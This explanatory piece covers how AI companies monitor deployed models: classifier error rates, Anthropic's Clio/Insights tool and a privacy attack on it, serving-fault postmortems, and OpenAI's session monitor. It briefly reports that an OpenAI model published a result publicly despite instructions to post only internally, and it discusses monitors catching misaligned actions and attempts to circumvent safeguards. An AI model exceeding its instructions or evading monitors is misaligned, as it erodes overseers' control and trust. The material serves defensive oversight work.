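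### Tracking how common a behaviour is

Feedback rates are quick to collect but don't measure any particular fault well. To track one behaviour, such as false claims about completed work, a company usually runs a classifier over a random sample of answers. For rare behaviours, most of the flags will be wrong. If a classifier catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of other answers, then in a million answers with 100 real cases it raises about 80 correct flags and 1,000 false ones. If the behaviour becomes twice as common, total flags rise only 7%, from about 1,080 to 1,160, which would be easy to overlook.

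The company can correct for these errors:

true rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

With the numbers above, this gives 0.01%, the correct rate. But if the team believes the false-flag rate is 0.11% when it is 0.10%, the estimate falls below zero. People therefore have to check a sample of flagged answers, and some unflagged ones, for every new model, because a change in style can alter the classifier's errors. The same checks are needed for comparisons between models, such as OpenAI's count of flags for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol across more than 54,000 simulated internal tasks. Splitting the counts by language, product and system prompt also helps, since the split by system prompt located the goblins.

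### Clio, now Anthropic Insights

A classifier finds only what somebody has defined. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to find patterns nobody had specified, without analysts reading the conversations:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants, while leaving out private details.
2. Software turns the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones.
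3. The tool drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. Claude writes a title and summary for each remaining group.
4. Claude checks the summaries for private information and removes any that contain it. Analysts then browse the groups, which the tool arranges from broad to narrow.

On 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, Anthropic's Clio tool recovered the right category 94% of the time, against 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. According to the post that accompanied the paper, *Clio* (2024), Anthropic used the tool to look for unexpected harms while launching a feature that let Claude operate a computer. The tool found a network of accounts generating spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. It also found harmful requests that existing classifiers had missed because users had framed them as translation.

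In August 2026, Anthropic changed the tool's name to Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The company kept the raw text and gave the groups only the aggregated results. METR's sample included conversations from before and after a model release, so that it could compare the two periods.

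The results depend heavily on how researchers word their questions. If a question asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in every one. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) therefore recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable", and warns that the summaries are sometimes overly negative interpretations. Anthropic removed one question from Oxford's results because it suspected that bad phrasing had produced misleading groups. Outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic.

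The privacy protections also limit what the tool can find. A fault in 1 of 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times in a sample of 250,000. If the minimum group size were 50, the tool would discard those 25 conversations even if it had grouped them correctly. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users per group substantially, which would protect people better but hide more of the rare faults.

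Researchers disagree about how well the privacy protections work. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks with the pilot data and failed to identify anyone. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that private details could still reach the summaries. They tested a local copy of the system with invented medical chats. Anthropic considers this kind of attack impractical on its live traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an adversary and that layers of heuristic protection can't replace formal guarantees.

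In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it". The pilot partly addresses this problem by letting outsiders choose the questions and publish unwelcome results, but Anthropic still runs the tool and supplies the data.

### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

A model can get worse for users even if its weights haven't changed. People began complaining about Claude in August 2025, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the problems to three separate faults in the software that served the model.

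| Fault | Began | Affected | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests went to servers set up for a longer context window | August 5 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, and 16% in the worst hour on August 31 | from September 4 |
| A misconfiguration produced stray characters and syntax errors | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the likeliest next token | August 25–26 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4–12 |

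The early complaints looked like normal variation because the fault affected so few requests. For example, if a company gets 100 complaints on an ordinary day, chance alone moves the count by about 10. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests and makes those users five times as likely to complain adds about three complaints a day. At 16% of requests, the same fault adds 64. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 pushed the misrouting toward that level, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the rise in complaints with the change.

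Averages also hid the fault because routing was "sticky", so a user who was sent to the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, and some had many. Counting affected users as well as affected requests would have shown how unevenly the fault affected users.

Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and canary groups missed the problem. The company says its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If misrouting lowered a test score by 20 points, a test that sampled all traffic while 0.8% was misrouted would show a drop of 0.16 points, while the same test run only on the affected servers would show the full 20. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working from broken implementations, and said it would run them continuously on its production systems.

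For months, the compiler bug had been masked by a workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a related, less serious fault. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause of that fault, and this exposed the bug. Its appearance could depend on which operations had run before and whether debugging tools were on.

### Working out what changed

When answers seem to get worse, the team can vary one part of the system and hold the rest still.

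| Possible cause | How to check |
| --- | --- |
| Model | run the old and new weights on the same stored conversations, with the same prompt and software |
| Users | run a fixed set of prompts every day, and compare live traffic within each topic and language |
| System prompt or product | restore the old version, or call the same model without the product around it |
| Serving software | run the same weights and prompts on every server type and compare with a trusted implementation |

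A change in what users ask can easily look like a change in the model. If 5% of coding answers and 1.25% of other answers are faulty, and coding makes up 20% of traffic, the overall fault rate is 2%. If coding grows to 40% of traffic, the overall rate rises to 2.75%, even though the rate for each kind of answer is unchanged.

These checks need exact records of what was running. Verma recommends storing a fingerprint of the rendered chat template with each run, because a template mismatch between training and testing can look like a loss of skill. A high rate of format errors in tests but none in training strongly suggests such a mismatch.

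A second investigation at Anthropic shows how far the product around a model can matter. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers complaints from March and April 2026. The company quickly confirmed that its API, which gives developers direct access to the models, was unaffected, and then traced the decline to three changes in its own products:

- On March 4 it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed this on April 7, after users said they would rather wait.
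- On March 26 it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. The fix came on April 10.
- On April 16 it told the model to keep its messages short. Several weeks of testing had found no regression. A broader set of tests, run while removing one line of the system prompt at a time, showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

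As in 2025, each change affected different users on a different schedule, and together they looked like a general decline. The deletion bug had got past code reviews, automated tests and staff who used the product. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce internally. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version, and plans soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence.

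### From an incident to the next round

Once the team has contained an incident, it can turn what went wrong into a lasting test:

1. Save the versions of the weights, system prompt, tools and serving software, along with the conversation if privacy rules allow.
2. Reproduce the fault several times to learn how often it recurs.
3. Write a test with varied versions of the situation, and confirm that the faulty system fails it and a sound one passes.
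4. Find the cause. If it lies in training, correct the data or the reward for the next round, and keep some versions of the test sealed.
5. Add the test to the regression checks for every later candidate.

If a server fault was the cause, the team should skip the retraining in step 4, because new preference pairs would teach the model to compensate for a fault that no longer exists.

OpenAI followed much of this process with the long-running model that it withdrew from internal use in 2026. It argues that tests built from incidents should match real sessions in situation and length. In one incident, the model published a result on a public site despite instructions to post it only internally. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. A rollback replaces the model but can't undo its earlier actions.

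The monitor that OpenAI tested on replayed incidents reads the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. In those replays, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions. OpenAI judged every action they missed to be of low severity, but did not publish the counts. It notes that a replayed model may not misbehave again, so a single clean replay is weak evidence. If a fault recurs in 40% of replays, one replay will miss it 60% of the time, but ten replays will all miss it only 0.6% of the time. In the several weeks between the model's return and the July report, OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

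### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the inference it covers. The overhead varies a lot between workloads, and not every product needs this monitoring. A company can estimate how common a behaviour is by checking a random 1% of answers. Checking every step makes sense mainly where a single action can cause serious harm, because sampling won't stop an agent from doing something dangerous in the other 99%.

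False alarms take up reviewers' time. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of 100,000 sessions a day produces 100 false alarms, which take 50 hours to review at half an hour each. Interruptions also inconvenience users. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less.

Privacy rules slowed Anthropic's investigation in 2025 because they limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The rules still seem worth the delay. A company can continuously run its own test prompts through the live system without reading anyone's messages, and can ask users who report a problem to share the conversation. These methods work well for server faults, which affect test prompts and private conversations alike, but less well for faults that depend on what people confide to the model.

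Slow harms are the hardest to monitor. A user's growing dependence on a chatbot, or loss of a skill, might take six months to show. A two-week A/B test would miss either one, and a company that updates its model every two months would have released three more versions by then. Keeping a small random group of users on the old model for longer would allow a comparison, but it would deny them improvements, including safety fixes. By the time the harm is visible, answers from the first model may already be in the training data for later ones.
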